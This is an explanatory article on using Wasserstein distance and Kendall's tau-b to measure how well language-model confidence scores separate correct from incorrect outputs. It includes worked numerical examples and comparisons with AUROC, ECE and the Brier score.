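# Wasserstein distance and Kendall's tau-b as measures of how well a confidence score separates correct from incorrect outputs

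## What does it mean for a confidence score to separate correct from incorrect outputs?

A confidence score is a number attached to one output of a model, such as an answer or a repaired piece of code, and it should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. People use these scores to decide which outputs to accept, check by hand or throw away. This works only if correct outputs tend to score higher than incorrect ones. A score's separation is the degree to which the two groups receive different scores, and much of the literature calls it discrimination.

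The Wasserstein distance and Kendall's tau-b both measure separation. The Wasserstein distance (W1) is the smallest average distance that the correct outputs' scores would have to move to match the distribution of the incorrect outputs' scores. Kendall's tau-b is a rank correlation that counts the pairs in which the correct output scores higher than the incorrect one, subtracts the pairs in which it scores lower, and adjusts for ties. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, applied both statistics to 14 language models that fixed bugs, patched security holes and acted on code reviewers' comments. They did this before calibrating the scores, which means converting them to probabilities that match how often the outputs are correct, and took high values of both statistics as a sign that a score was fit for calibration.

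Separation varies widely in practice. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) plots the confidence of correct and incorrect reasoning traces for three pairings of model and benchmark. The two distributions are well separated for DS-R1-7B on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), but nearly coincide for LLaMA-3.1-8B on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For Qwen2.5-Math on SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), the incorrect traces have the higher mean confidence, so favouring high scores there risks favouring errors.

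### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the scores that take the least computation are summaries of those probabilities. Different summaries can give very different scores. Suppose a code fix has 20 tokens, 19 with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.40. The arithmetic mean is 0.96, the geometric mean, which Lin and colleagues call the normalised sequence likelihood, is 0.95, and the minimum is 0.40. If the low-probability token is the edit that decides whether the fix works, both means obscure its low probability. They also place nearly every output near the top of the scale.

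Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is and use the percentage it states as the score. Models tend to answer in round numbers, so many outputs get the same score. One can also sample several answers to the same question and use the share that agree with the chosen answer. With ten samples, that share can take only ten values, so ties are common here too. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, list two other sources of confidence scores: measurements of the model's internal states, and a second model that learns to predict whether the first is right.

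A confidence score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that the output is correct. A token probability, for example, is the chance of that token given the text before it. If a bug has four equally good fixes, a model may split its probability among them and give a correct fix a low score.

### Where the labels come from

The correctness label is 1 if a person or program judged the output correct and 0 if not. These labels are often less reliable than they look.

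Lin and colleagues used three labels of correctness for code. Exact match requires the output to be identical to the reference fix, apart from whitespace. Edit progress requires the output to be fewer edits away from the reference than the submitted code was. Checks passed requires the output to clear the warning from a static analysis tool (a program that inspects code without running it) and trigger no new one. On 1,041 security vulnerabilities, the model Qwen2.5-72B was correct 3.7% of the time by exact match, 16.0% by edit progress and 70.2% by checks passed. The outputs and their confidence scores are the same under each label, but about 39 outputs count as correct under exact match and about 730 under checks passed. Every statistic that compares correct with incorrect outputs therefore changes with the label, so a separation figure means very little unless the label is reported with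 it.

The choice of label can also change which score looks best. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight kinds of score on four models and four question-answering datasets, varying only the labelling method. Both the measured separation and the ranking of the scores changed. They explain that labelling errors unrelated to the score add noise and pull results towards chance without favouring any score, while errors that share a cause with a score give it an unfair advantage.

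Answer length can affect both the confidence score and the correctness label. The probability of a whole answer falls with every token it contains, and a common labelling method, ROUGE-L in its F1 form, measures word overlap with a reference answer and favours short answers. A long correct answer can therefore receive a low score and a mistaken label of 0, which counts as a successfully detected error even though the answer was correct. Under labels of this kind, counting tokens or characters was competitive with real confidence scores, but it came last when another language model judged the answers.

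Human labelling doesn't remove the problem. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters marked answers to factual questions and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.853. An audit then found that both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rubric had a separate category for abstention. The audit moved 247 replies to that category. A reply that only asks which team the user means is neither correct nor incorrect. Agreement between the raters could not reveal the mistake because both had made it.

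### Separation and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are correct, so that 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. A score can be calibrated without separating correct from incorrect outputs, and vice versa. Three standard measures show the difference. Here N is the number of outputs, s is an output's score and y is its label.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by score, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean score. If a bin holds n of the N outputs, with accuracy a and mean score c, then ECE = Σ (n/N) · |a − c|, summed over the bins.

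The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the label, (1/N) Σ (s − y)². It needs no bins, but it combines calibration and separation in one number.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct output scores above a random incorrect one, with a tie counted as half: P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻), where s⁺ is the score of the correct output and s⁻ that of the incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct output scores above every incorrect one. Sadi and colleagues, for instance, found that models' unprompted hedging predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.56.

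A model that is correct on 60 of 100 outputs could have either of two confidence scores. The constant score is 0.60 for every output. The squeezed score is 1.00 for every correct output and 0.98 for every incorrect one.

| Score | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.60 for all | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Squeezed: 1.00 if correct, 0.98 if not | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

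The constant score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between outputs. The squeezed score orders the outputs without mistakes but gives 98% confidence to outputs that are always wrong. Someone choosing by ECE or the Brier score alone would pick the constant score. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same point more generally in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A predictor that always predicts the average label and the best possible predictor are both perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough to distinguish them.

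Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A constant score of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another score equaled the chance that any answer to the given question is correct, regardless of which answer was being scored. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which are both good results, but it cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. Separation over a whole dataset may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

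ECE has its own weakness, which is that a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) show this in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* with two equally common inputs, one with label 0 and one with label 1. Predicting ½ for both gives an ECE of 0. If the first prediction is lowered slightly and the second is raised by the same amount, the predictions rank the inputs perfectly, but the ECE, computed without bins, jumps to almost ½. With equal-width bins, the result depends on the number of bins. An even number puts a boundary at ½ and gives an ECE of about ½, while an odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin and gives 0.

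The squeezed score also shows that separation involves both order and distance. It ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, but the two groups are only 0.02 apart. Because AUROC depends only on order, *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports the "Confidence Gap" alongside it, which is the mean score of the correct outputs minus the mean score of the incorrect ones. The paper's rationale is that people read the raw number and don't see the ranking. Similarly, tau-b measures order and W1 measures distance.

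### Why measure separation before calibrating?

Calibration after training leaves the model unchanged and uses outputs with known labels to learn a function from the old score to a new one. *Combining Priors with Experience* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes two well-known methods of this kind, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of correctness y on the score s. The new score is σ(ws + β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and w and β are fitted to the data. Isotonic regression finds the function g that minimizes Σ (y − g(s))² among all functions that never decrease as the score rises. The result is a step function.

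Both methods take the score as their only input, so outputs with equal scores before calibration have equal scores after it. Mapping 1.00 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 repairs the squeezed score, but no mapping can repair the constant score, because one input value can only produce one output value. Separation is worth checking first because a function of the same score can often fix bad calibration but cannot supply missing separation. The check also requires only labelled outputs and no fitting.

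A confidence score can appear well calibrated without separating correct from incorrect outputs. Lin and colleagues report that earlier attempts to calibrate program repair with Platt scaling gave nearly every output in the test set the same probability. If that probability is close to the model's accuracy, the ECE is close to zero even though the score is useless. They disregard ECE and the Brier score in such cases.

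We shouldn't expect calibration to improve the ranking of outputs. Platt scaling with a positive w preserves the order, and isotonic regression can give neighbouring outputs the same score but cannot swap them. In *Knowing When to Answer*, Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reject temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities, because it preserves the ranking and so cannot help a model choose which questions to answer. This claim is slightly too strong, because with more than two possible answers the method works on the whole set of raw outputs, and some questions can change places in the ranking. The argument does hold for any increasing function of a single score.

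### Other uses of the same two statistics

Both statistics have other meanings elsewhere in research on models. W1 is the most likely to cause confusion, because calibration researchers also use it to measure how far a score is from perfect calibration. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the smallest Wasserstein distance (which it calls earth mover's distance) between the joint distribution of predictions and labels and any perfectly calibrated one. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) illustrates a closely related quantity by treating each input as a weight on a line from 0 to 1, placed at its prediction. The weights are then moved as little as possible until the average chance of a positive label at every occupied point equals that point's position.

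A small distance from calibration is good, while a large W1 distance between the scores of correct and incorrect outputs is good. Neither distance determines the other. The constant score has distance 0 from calibration and distance 0 between the two groups. A score of 1 for every correct output and 0 for every incorrect one also has distance 0 from calibration, but its distance between the groups is 1. The squeezed score has distance 0.39 from calibration and 0.02 between the groups.

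Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, use W1 for another comparison, between a model's token probabilities and the odds that a prompt implies. This comparison doesn't use correctness labels. When a prompt described a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o put 99.7% on red, where 50.2% would have been right.

Kendall's tau most often compares two rankings, such as two benchmarks' rankings of the same models. A high value then means that the benchmarks rank the models similarly. It does not show whether any model's confidence is higher when its output is correct.

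### Ten outputs as a running example

We can compute both statistics by hand on a small dataset. It has N = 10 outputs, of which m = 6 are correct and k = 4 are incorrect, so the share correct is p = 0.6.

| Output | Confidence score | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1 |
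| 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0 |

Correct outputs are mostly at the top of the table and incorrect ones mostly at the bottom, with some overlap in between. Correct and incorrect outputs are tied at scores of 0.90 and 0.70, and the order within each tie is arbitrary.

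## What does the Wasserstein distance measure, and how is it computed?

If the scores of the correct outputs are pictured as one pile of earth and the scores of the incorrect outputs as another, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn the first pile into the second. Work here is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. Gaspard Monge posed the problem of minimizing this work in 1781, according to *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (Sauerberg, 2026).

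### Moving one group's scores onto the other's

Each pile has a total weight of 1, however many outputs it contains. In the running example, each of the six correct outputs therefore weighs 1/6 and each of the four incorrect ones weighs 1/4. A transport plan specifies how much weight goes from each correct output's score to each incorrect output's score. If π_ij is the weight that goes from correct output i to incorrect output j, then

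W1 = min Σ_i Σ_j π_ij · |s_i − s_j|.

The minimum is over all plans that move all the weight out of each correct output (Σ_j π_ij = 1/m) and the full required weight into each incorrect one (Σ_i π_ij = 1/k). Lin and colleagues give the distance in this form. Since the weights in a plan add up to 1, the sum is an average distance, in the same units as the score. The subscript 1 in W1 is the power to which each move's length is raised. W2 squares the lengths, so a few long moves can dominate the result.

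Finding the optimal plan can be hard in general, but confidence scores lie on a line, so we can find it by sorting both groups and matching them from the lowest score up. The groups in the example differ in size, so we divide the weights into twelfths. Each correct output supplies two twelfths, and each incorrect output receives three.

| Twelfths moved | From (correct) | To (incorrect) | Distance |
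|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each distance by the number of twelfths moved that far and adding the results gives 2.20, so W1 = 2.20/12 = 0.183. A worse plan, such as matching the lowest correct scores with the highest incorrect ones, gives a larger average distance of 0.317.

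Each group has a total weight of 1, so W1 doesn't depend directly on the share of correct outputs, but each output in the smaller group carries more weight. Only about 39 of Qwen2.5-72B's vulnerability fixes are correct by exact match, so each of them carries about 26 times the weight of an incorrect one.

### The area between two curves

There is a second way to compute W1, which needs no plan. Let F₁(t) be the share of correct outputs that score t or lower, and F₀(t) the same share for incorrect outputs. These are the cumulative distribution functions of the two groups. Each one climbs from 0 to 1 in steps as t passes the scores, and W1 is the area between them:

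W1 = ∫ |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| dt.

Both functions are flat between neighbouring scores, so the area is a sum of rectangles.

| Scores from | to | F₀ (incorrect) | F₁ (correct) | Gap | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 2/4 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.0500 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 2/4 | 1/6 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.0333 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 3/4 | 2/6 | 0.417 | 0.10 | 0.0417 |
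| 0.80 | 0.90 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.167 | 0.05 | 0.0083 |

The areas add up to 0.183 again. Both functions are 0 below 0.40 and 1 from 0.95 upwards, so those stretches add no area.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that the two methods always agree. For any point t on the scale, a share F₁(t) of the correct pile starts at or below t and a share F₀(t) must end up there, so every plan must carry at least |F₀(t) − F₁(t)| of the weight across t. Adding this up over all points gives a lower bound on any plan's total weight times distance. Bottom-up matching reaches this bound because it never carries weight across the same point in both directions.

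The area can also be interpreted in terms of thresholds. Suppose someone accepts every output that scores above t. They accept a share 1 − F₁(t) of the correct outputs and a share 1 − F₀(t) of the incorrect ones, so the gap between the curves at t is the difference between these shares. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, use this to compare the risk scores of two demographic groups. They show that W1 divided by the length of the score range is the average size of the gap when every threshold in the range is equally likely.

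In the running example, a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 accepts, on average, 18.3 percentage points more of the correct outputs than of the incorrect ones. That average includes many thresholds nobody would choose, such as those below 0.40, which accept everything. A threshold between 0.50 and 0.60 accepts all of the correct outputs and only half of the incorrect ones, a gap of 50 points. W1 is therefore a poor guide to how well the best threshold would perform.

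### When W1 is just a difference in means

The correct outputs in the example have a mean score of 4.85/6 = 0.808, and the incorrect ones have a mean of 2.50/4 = 0.625. The difference is 0.183, which equals W1.

Take any transport plan and count moves down the scale as positive and moves up as negative. The average signed move is the mean of the correct scores minus the mean of the incorrect ones, whatever the plan, because each plan starts from the same pile and ends with the same pile. The average length of the moves can't be smaller than the size of the average signed move. Hence

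W1 ≥ |mean score of correct outputs − mean score of incorrect outputs|.

The two sides are equal if the optimal plan moves all the weight in one direction. This happens under stochastic dominance, meaning that at every threshold, the share of correct outputs scoring above it is at least as large as the share of incorrect outputs. F₁ then never exceeds F₀, so bottom-up matching never moves weight up the scale. The running example meets this condition because F₀ is at least as large as F₁ in every row of the table of areas.

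Sauerberg derives an exact formula for the remaining cases. Let U be the area where the correct outputs are ahead (F₁ below F₀) and V the area where the incorrect outputs are ahead. The difference in means is U − V and W1 is U + V, so

W1 = |difference in means| + 2 · min(U, V).

The last term is zero when the curves don't cross. When they cross, gaps in opposite directions offset each other in the difference in means, but W1 adds them as separation.

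W1 can mislead badly when an error has high confidence. Suppose that output 4 in the running example, which is incorrect, scores 1.00 instead of 0.90. An error now has the highest score, and the confidence score separates correct from incorrect outputs less well. AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.69, and the difference in means falls from 0.183 to 0.158. But the curves now cross at 0.90, with U = 0.175 and V = 0.017, and W1 rises to 0.192. Anyone who compared the two versions by W1 alone would choose the one with the more confident error.

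Sauerberg compared 69,188 pairs of populations and found that the survival curves crossed in 59.8% of them, but usually by so little that the distance nearly equaled the difference in mean age at death. For confidence scores, subtracting the difference in means from W1 shows how much crossing matters. If the two are nearly equal, W1 adds almost no information beyond the means. If W1 is much larger, the curves cross substantially and a single number is a poor summary.

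### Older statistics built on the same difference

Statisticians used the difference in means long before anyone applied W1 to language models. For a model that predicts the probability of an event, such as a death or a disease, it is the mean prediction for people who had the event minus the mean prediction for people who did not. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* calls this difference Yates's discrimination slope, and much of the literature on medical prediction shortens the name to the discrimination slope. Tjur proposed the same quantity in 2009 as the "coefficient of discrimination", a substitute for R² (the share of variation that a model explains) in logistic regression.

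*Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* gives an example with age as the only predictor of death in hospital. The mean predicted risk was 0.331 for the patients who died and 0.115 for those who survived, so Tjur's coefficient, the difference between the two means, was 0.22.

The difference in means is also the average score difference over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. In the running example, the 24 differences average 0.183. AUROC uses the same 24 pairs but records only which output scored higher. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* describes the discrimination slope as a parametric version of AUROC.

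Medical statisticians have already argued about the main weakness of these statistics, in a debate over the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). The IDI is the discrimination slope of a new model minus that of an old one, and researchers used it to judge whether a new biomarker improved predictions. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, objected that a poorly calibrated model can score better on this measure. In their simulations, even the model that had generated the data, which is the best possible model, could be altered to score higher without adding any information. AUROC and the Brier score did not have this fault.

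Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) quantified the problem in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, in which about 30% had the event, and compared the true probabilities with distorted versions. One version doubled the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which pushes predictions towards 0 and 1. Another divided every probability below the overall event rate by ten and moved every probability above that rate nine tenths of the way to 1.

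| Predictions | Discrimination slope (higher is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.163 | 0.746 | 0.177 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.216 | 0.746 | 0.190 |
| Pushed towards 0 or 1 around the event rate | 0.320 | 0.746 | 0.270 |

The most distorted predictions have almost twice the discrimination slope of the true ones. Van Calster and colleagues call this measure improper, meaning that wrong probabilities can score better on average than the right ones, and they advise against using it. They also hold that a measure of discrimination should depend only on ranks, so they don't class the discrimination slope as one.

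The same criticism applies to W1. Among outputs with a calibrated score of s, the ratio of correct to incorrect ones is s/(1 − s), which grows with s. The scores of correct outputs therefore stochastically dominate those of incorrect ones, so W1 equals the difference in mean scores. Any increasing transformation of the score preserves this dominance. The slopes in the table are therefore also values of W1, apart from sampling error, and exaggeration raises both. In the running example, doubling the log-odds of all ten scores raises W1 from 0.183 to 0.248 and worsens the Brier score from 0.202 to 0.216, without changing the order of the outputs.

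Leening and colleagues replied to Hilden and Gerds, as Enserro and Miller (2025) report in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*. Leening and colleagues considered the example inapplicable because a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method for logistic regression, automatically gets the average prediction right. They added that researchers should make sure a model is well calibrated before judging a new marker.

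This defence doesn't apply to raw confidence scores, because nobody has fitted them to the correctness labels. Lin and colleagues compute W1 before calibration, the opposite of the order that Leening and colleagues recommend. Exaggeration does less harm at that stage than in a finished medical model, because the calibration that follows can correct it. But it still distorts comparisons between scores, since one score can have a higher W1 than another because its scale is more spread out, even though it contains no more information about which outputs are correct.

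### W1 depends on the scale of the score

The simplest case is a linear change of scale. If we replace every score s in the running example with 0.95 + 0.05s, the scores run from 0.97 to 0.9975. The outputs stay in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged, but every distance between scores shrinks by a factor of 20, and W1 drops from 0.183 to 0.009.

Such a change can easily occur in practice. Suppose every output has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 1 and the remaining token a probability of s. The minimum token probability is then s, and the average is (19 + s)/20 = 0.95 + 0.05s. The two scores contain the same information, but the minimum has 20 times the W1 of the average.

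Lin and colleagues expected scores that concentrate on the least certain tokens, such as the minimum, to have a higher W1 than averages over the whole output, and they took a higher W1 to reflect wider separation. On real outputs, the minimum may well be the more informative score, but it would tend to have the higher W1 even if it weren't, because its values are spread over a wider scale. A higher raw W1 is therefore not enough to show that one score is better than another.

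W1 is safer for comparing two models on the same score, or one model before and after a change, although the spread of the scores may still shift. Several methods remove the units so that W1 can be compared between different scores.

One of the two approaches in the paper by Becker and colleagues is to divide the distance by the range of the scores. Dividing by the possible range, from 0 to 1, leaves the distance unchanged, so the problem remains. Dividing by the observed range, which is 0.55 in the running example, gives 0.33 both before and after the linear change. However, the observed range depends on only the highest and lowest scores, so one unusually low score can change the result a lot.

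**The standardized W1 is W1 divided by the pooled standard deviation**, which is the typical spread of scores within the two groups. The pooled standard deviation is √(S/(N − 2)), where S is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their own group's mean. For the running example it is √(0.2396/8) = 0.173, so the standardized W1 is 0.183/0.173 = 1.06. The linear change divides both numbers by 20, so the ratio stays at 1.06. When one group dominates the other, the ratio equals the absolute value of the standardized mean difference, Cohen's d.

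Standardizing discards the distance between the groups on the original scale. A ratio of 1.06 could come from groups that are 0.18 apart or 0.009 apart, and someone reading the raw scores would notice the difference. Standardizing also cancels only linear changes to the scores. If we convert the ten scores to log-odds, W1 becomes 1.00 and the ratio becomes 0.97, although the order of the outputs stays the same. The ratio is undefined for the squeezed score, because its values don't vary within either group and the pooled standard deviation is therefore zero.

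Becker and colleagues prefer to replace each score with its relative rank among all the scores and compute W1 on those ranks. The result then stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, including conversion to log-odds. They prefer this partly because a company could otherwise make its score look fairer by stretching the parts of the scale where two groups differ little and compressing the parts where they differ a lot. A developer could similarly inflate the W1 of a confidence score by stretching the scale where correct and incorrect outputs are furthest apart.

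Replacing scores with ranks discards the distances between them, so the squeezed score gets the same value as a score of 1 for every correct output and 0 for every incorrect one. Using ranks may be the right choice if calibration will reset the scale anyway, but the reason for using W1 alongside a measure of order was that it measures distance.

### W1 has no direction

W1 stays the same if the two groups swap places, because moving the correct pile onto the incorrect one takes as much work as moving it back. If the labels in the running example were reversed, so that the six higher-scoring outputs were incorrect and the four lower-scoring ones correct, W1 would still be 0.183, but accepting high scores would mean accepting mostly errors. Such a reversal is a realistic danger, as Qwen2.5-Math's confidence on SVAMP showed. Also, because W1 can't be negative, chance alone will usually push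 it above zero even for a useless score.

Becker and colleagues found such a reversal in a credit model trained on 1,000 German borrowers. They used W1 on ranks to compare the scores of women and men who were good risks. When the model had the borrower's sex as an input, the distance was 0.083, and 99% of it came from thresholds that disadvantaged women. After they removed sex from the inputs, the distance fell to 0.048, and 93% of it came from thresholds that favoured women, although a distance this small could easily have arisen by chance. They could see the change of direction only because they had split the distance into a positive and a negative part. For confidence scores, the equivalent parts are U and V, and the sign of U − V shows which group has the higher mean.

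When one group dominates the other, the sign of the difference in means shows which group tends to score higher, but it is not enough when the two groups differ in shape. Suppose that all correct outputs score 0.5, while half of the incorrect ones score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. This could happen if a model had low confidence in its guesses and high confidence in widespread misconceptions. Matching the two distributions means moving half the weight down by 0.4 and half up by 0.4, so W1 = 0.4. That is more than twice the value in the running example, where high scores do go with correct outputs. Yet both groups have a mean of 0.5, and AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

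W1 detects a real separation in this case, because a rule that accepted only scores near 0.5 would pick out the correct outputs without a mistake. But it isn't the kind a confidence score should have, because raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 removes half of the errors, while raising it to 0.6 removes every correct output and leaves only errors.

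## What does Kendall's tau-b measure when the other variable is only right or wrong?

Unlike W1, Kendall's tau-b indicates direction. It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when correct outputs tend to score higher than incorrect ones and negative when they tend to score lower. Reversing the labels in the running example changes tau-b from 0.414 to −0.414 but leaves W1 unchanged. When all the correct outputs score 0.5 and the incorrect ones are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, tau-b is 0, because a correct output is as likely to score below an incorrect one as above it.

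Tau-b uses only the order of the scores. To compute it, we take the outputs two at a time and check whether the score and the label put them in the same order.

### Counting pairs

N outputs form T = N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the ten outputs of the running example form 45. A pair is concordant if one output is correct, the other is incorrect and the correct one has the higher score. It is discordant if the correct one has the lower score. It is tied if the two outputs have the same label or the same score. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs,

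tau-b = (P − Q) / √((T − Ts) · m · k),

where Ts is the number of pairs with equal scores.

The general formula, which Lin and colleagues use, has (T − Ts)(T − Ty) under the square root, where Ty is the number of pairs tied on the second variable. When that variable is a correctness label, T − Ty is the number of pairs with one correct and one incorrect output. With m correct outputs and k incorrect ones, there are m · k such pairs, or 6 · 4 = 24 in the example. The other 21 pairs, 15 with two correct outputs and 6 with two incorrect ones, are tied on the label, so they can't be concordant or discordant.

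To find P and Q, we compare each incorrect output with the six correct ones.

| Incorrect output | Score | Correct outputs scoring higher | Correct outputs with the same score | Correct outputs scoring lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 17 | 3 | 4 |

So P = 17 and Q = 4. For Ts we need all pairs with equal scores, including those with the same label. A group of t equal scores contributes t(t − 1)/2 pairs, according to SAS's *Kendall's Tau-b Correlation Coefficient*, a page of documentation for a statistics package. The three outputs at 0.90 contribute 3 pairs and the two at 0.70 contribute 1, so Ts = 4. The tie that doesn't appear in the table is between outputs 2 and 3, which are both correct. Hence

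tau-b = (17 − 4) / √(41 · 24) = 13/31.37 = 0.414.

The same counts give AUROC, with a tie counted as half: (17 + 1.5)/24 = 0.771.

### How a measure for two rankings came to be used on labels

Kendall (1938) proposed the original coefficient, (P − Q)/T, for two rankings of the same objects in *A new measure of rank correlation*. Statisticians now call it tau-a. Kendall introduced the correction for ties that turns it into tau-b in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945).

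A correctness label has only two values, so it produces many ties. Whitfield (1947), in *Rank Correlation Between 2 Variables, One of Which Is Ranked*, extended Kendall's tau to this case by treating a yes-or-no variable as a ranking in which all the data are tied at two values. Psychologists often wanted to compare a test result with an external criterion that a person either met or didn't. According to Whitfield, they usually divided the ranking into two classes as well and computed a chi-squared statistic from the two-by-two table. This discards the order within each class, much as replacing a confidence score with "high" or "low" would.

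Whitfield had also reinvented what most textbooks call the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another. According to Berry, Mielke and Johnston's *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (2012), at least six researchers or pairs of researchers developed it independently. The test's statistic U is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group has the higher value, plus half the ties between the groups. With correct outputs as the first group, U = 18.5 in the running example, and AUROC is U/(m · k). The numerator of tau comes from the same pair counts, since P − Q = 2U − m · k = 37 − 24 = 13.

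### From AUROC to tau-b

Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*, describes tau-b as the geometric mean of two simpler quantities, with a minus sign if both are negative. Each is P − Q divided by a different number of pairs.

Dividing by the 24 pairs with different labels gives 13/24 = 0.542. If we draw one correct and one incorrect output at random, the correct one scores higher 71% of the time and lower 17% of the time, and 0.542 is the difference. Dividing by the 41 pairs with different scores gives 13/41 = 0.317. For a random pair of this kind, this is the chance that only the higher-scoring output is correct, minus the chance that only the lower-scoring one is. Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two values, √(0.542 · 0.317) = 0.414.

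The first quantity, which statisticians call Somers' D, equals 2 · AUROC − 1. To see this, let E be the number of pairs with different labels and equal scores. Every pair with different labels is concordant, discordant or tied on the score, so P + Q + E = m · k. Since AUROC = (P + E/2)/(m · k),

2 · AUROC − 1 = (2P + E − P − Q − E)/(m · k) = (P − Q)/(m · k).

We can therefore replace P − Q in the formula for tau-b with m · k · (2 · AUROC − 1), which gives

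**tau-b = (2 · AUROC − 1) · √(m · k/(T − Ts)).**

In the running example this is 0.542 · √(24/41) = 0.542 · 0.765 = 0.414, as before.

Only the first factor depends on whether correct outputs score above incorrect ones. The second depends only on the number of correct and incorrect outputs and the number of tied scores. If two confidence scores for the same outputs have no ties, the second factor is the same for both, so tau-b and AUROC rank them in the same order, and reporting both measures adds nothing to the comparison.

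This also means that tau-b is reliable for Lin and colleagues' main comparison, which was between five confidence scores on the same model, task and label. The share of correct outputs is the same for all five, so if ties are rare, the score with the highest tau-b also has the highest AUROC. Tau-b is less reliable for comparisons between models, because that share can differ.

### Why perfect separation doesn't give a tau-b of 1

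Suppose that no scores are tied. The second factor is then √(m · k/T). Writing m = pN and k = (1 − p)N, we get

m · k/T = 2p(1 − p) · N/(N − 1),

and for large N the last fraction is almost 1. An AUROC of 1 therefore gives a tau-b of only √(2p(1 − p)). This ceiling is highest when half of the outputs are correct, and even then it is √0.5 = 0.707.

The ceiling comes from the second of Newson's two quantities. A score without ties orders every pair of outputs, but the label cannot order two correct outputs or two incorrect ones. In a large sample, at least half of all pairs have the same label. The denominator of tau-b includes these pairs through T − Ts, even though no score could make them concordant.

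| Share correct (p) | Pairs with different labels | Highest possible tau-b | Tau-b when AUROC is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.424 |
| 0.3 | 42% | 0.648 | 0.389 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.424 | 0.255 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 0.308 | 0.185 |

In a large sample without tied scores, a tau-b of 0.424 means perfect separation (an AUROC of 1) if 10% of the outputs are correct, but an AUROC of 0.80 if half are correct.

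The values in the table stay the same if p and 1 − p are swapped, so a model that is right 90% of the time has the same ceiling as one that is right 10% of the time. If a model improves from 50% to 90% correct while its AUROC stays at 0.80, its tau-b falls from 0.42 to 0.25. Anyone tracking only tau-b would conclude that the confidence score had become worse.

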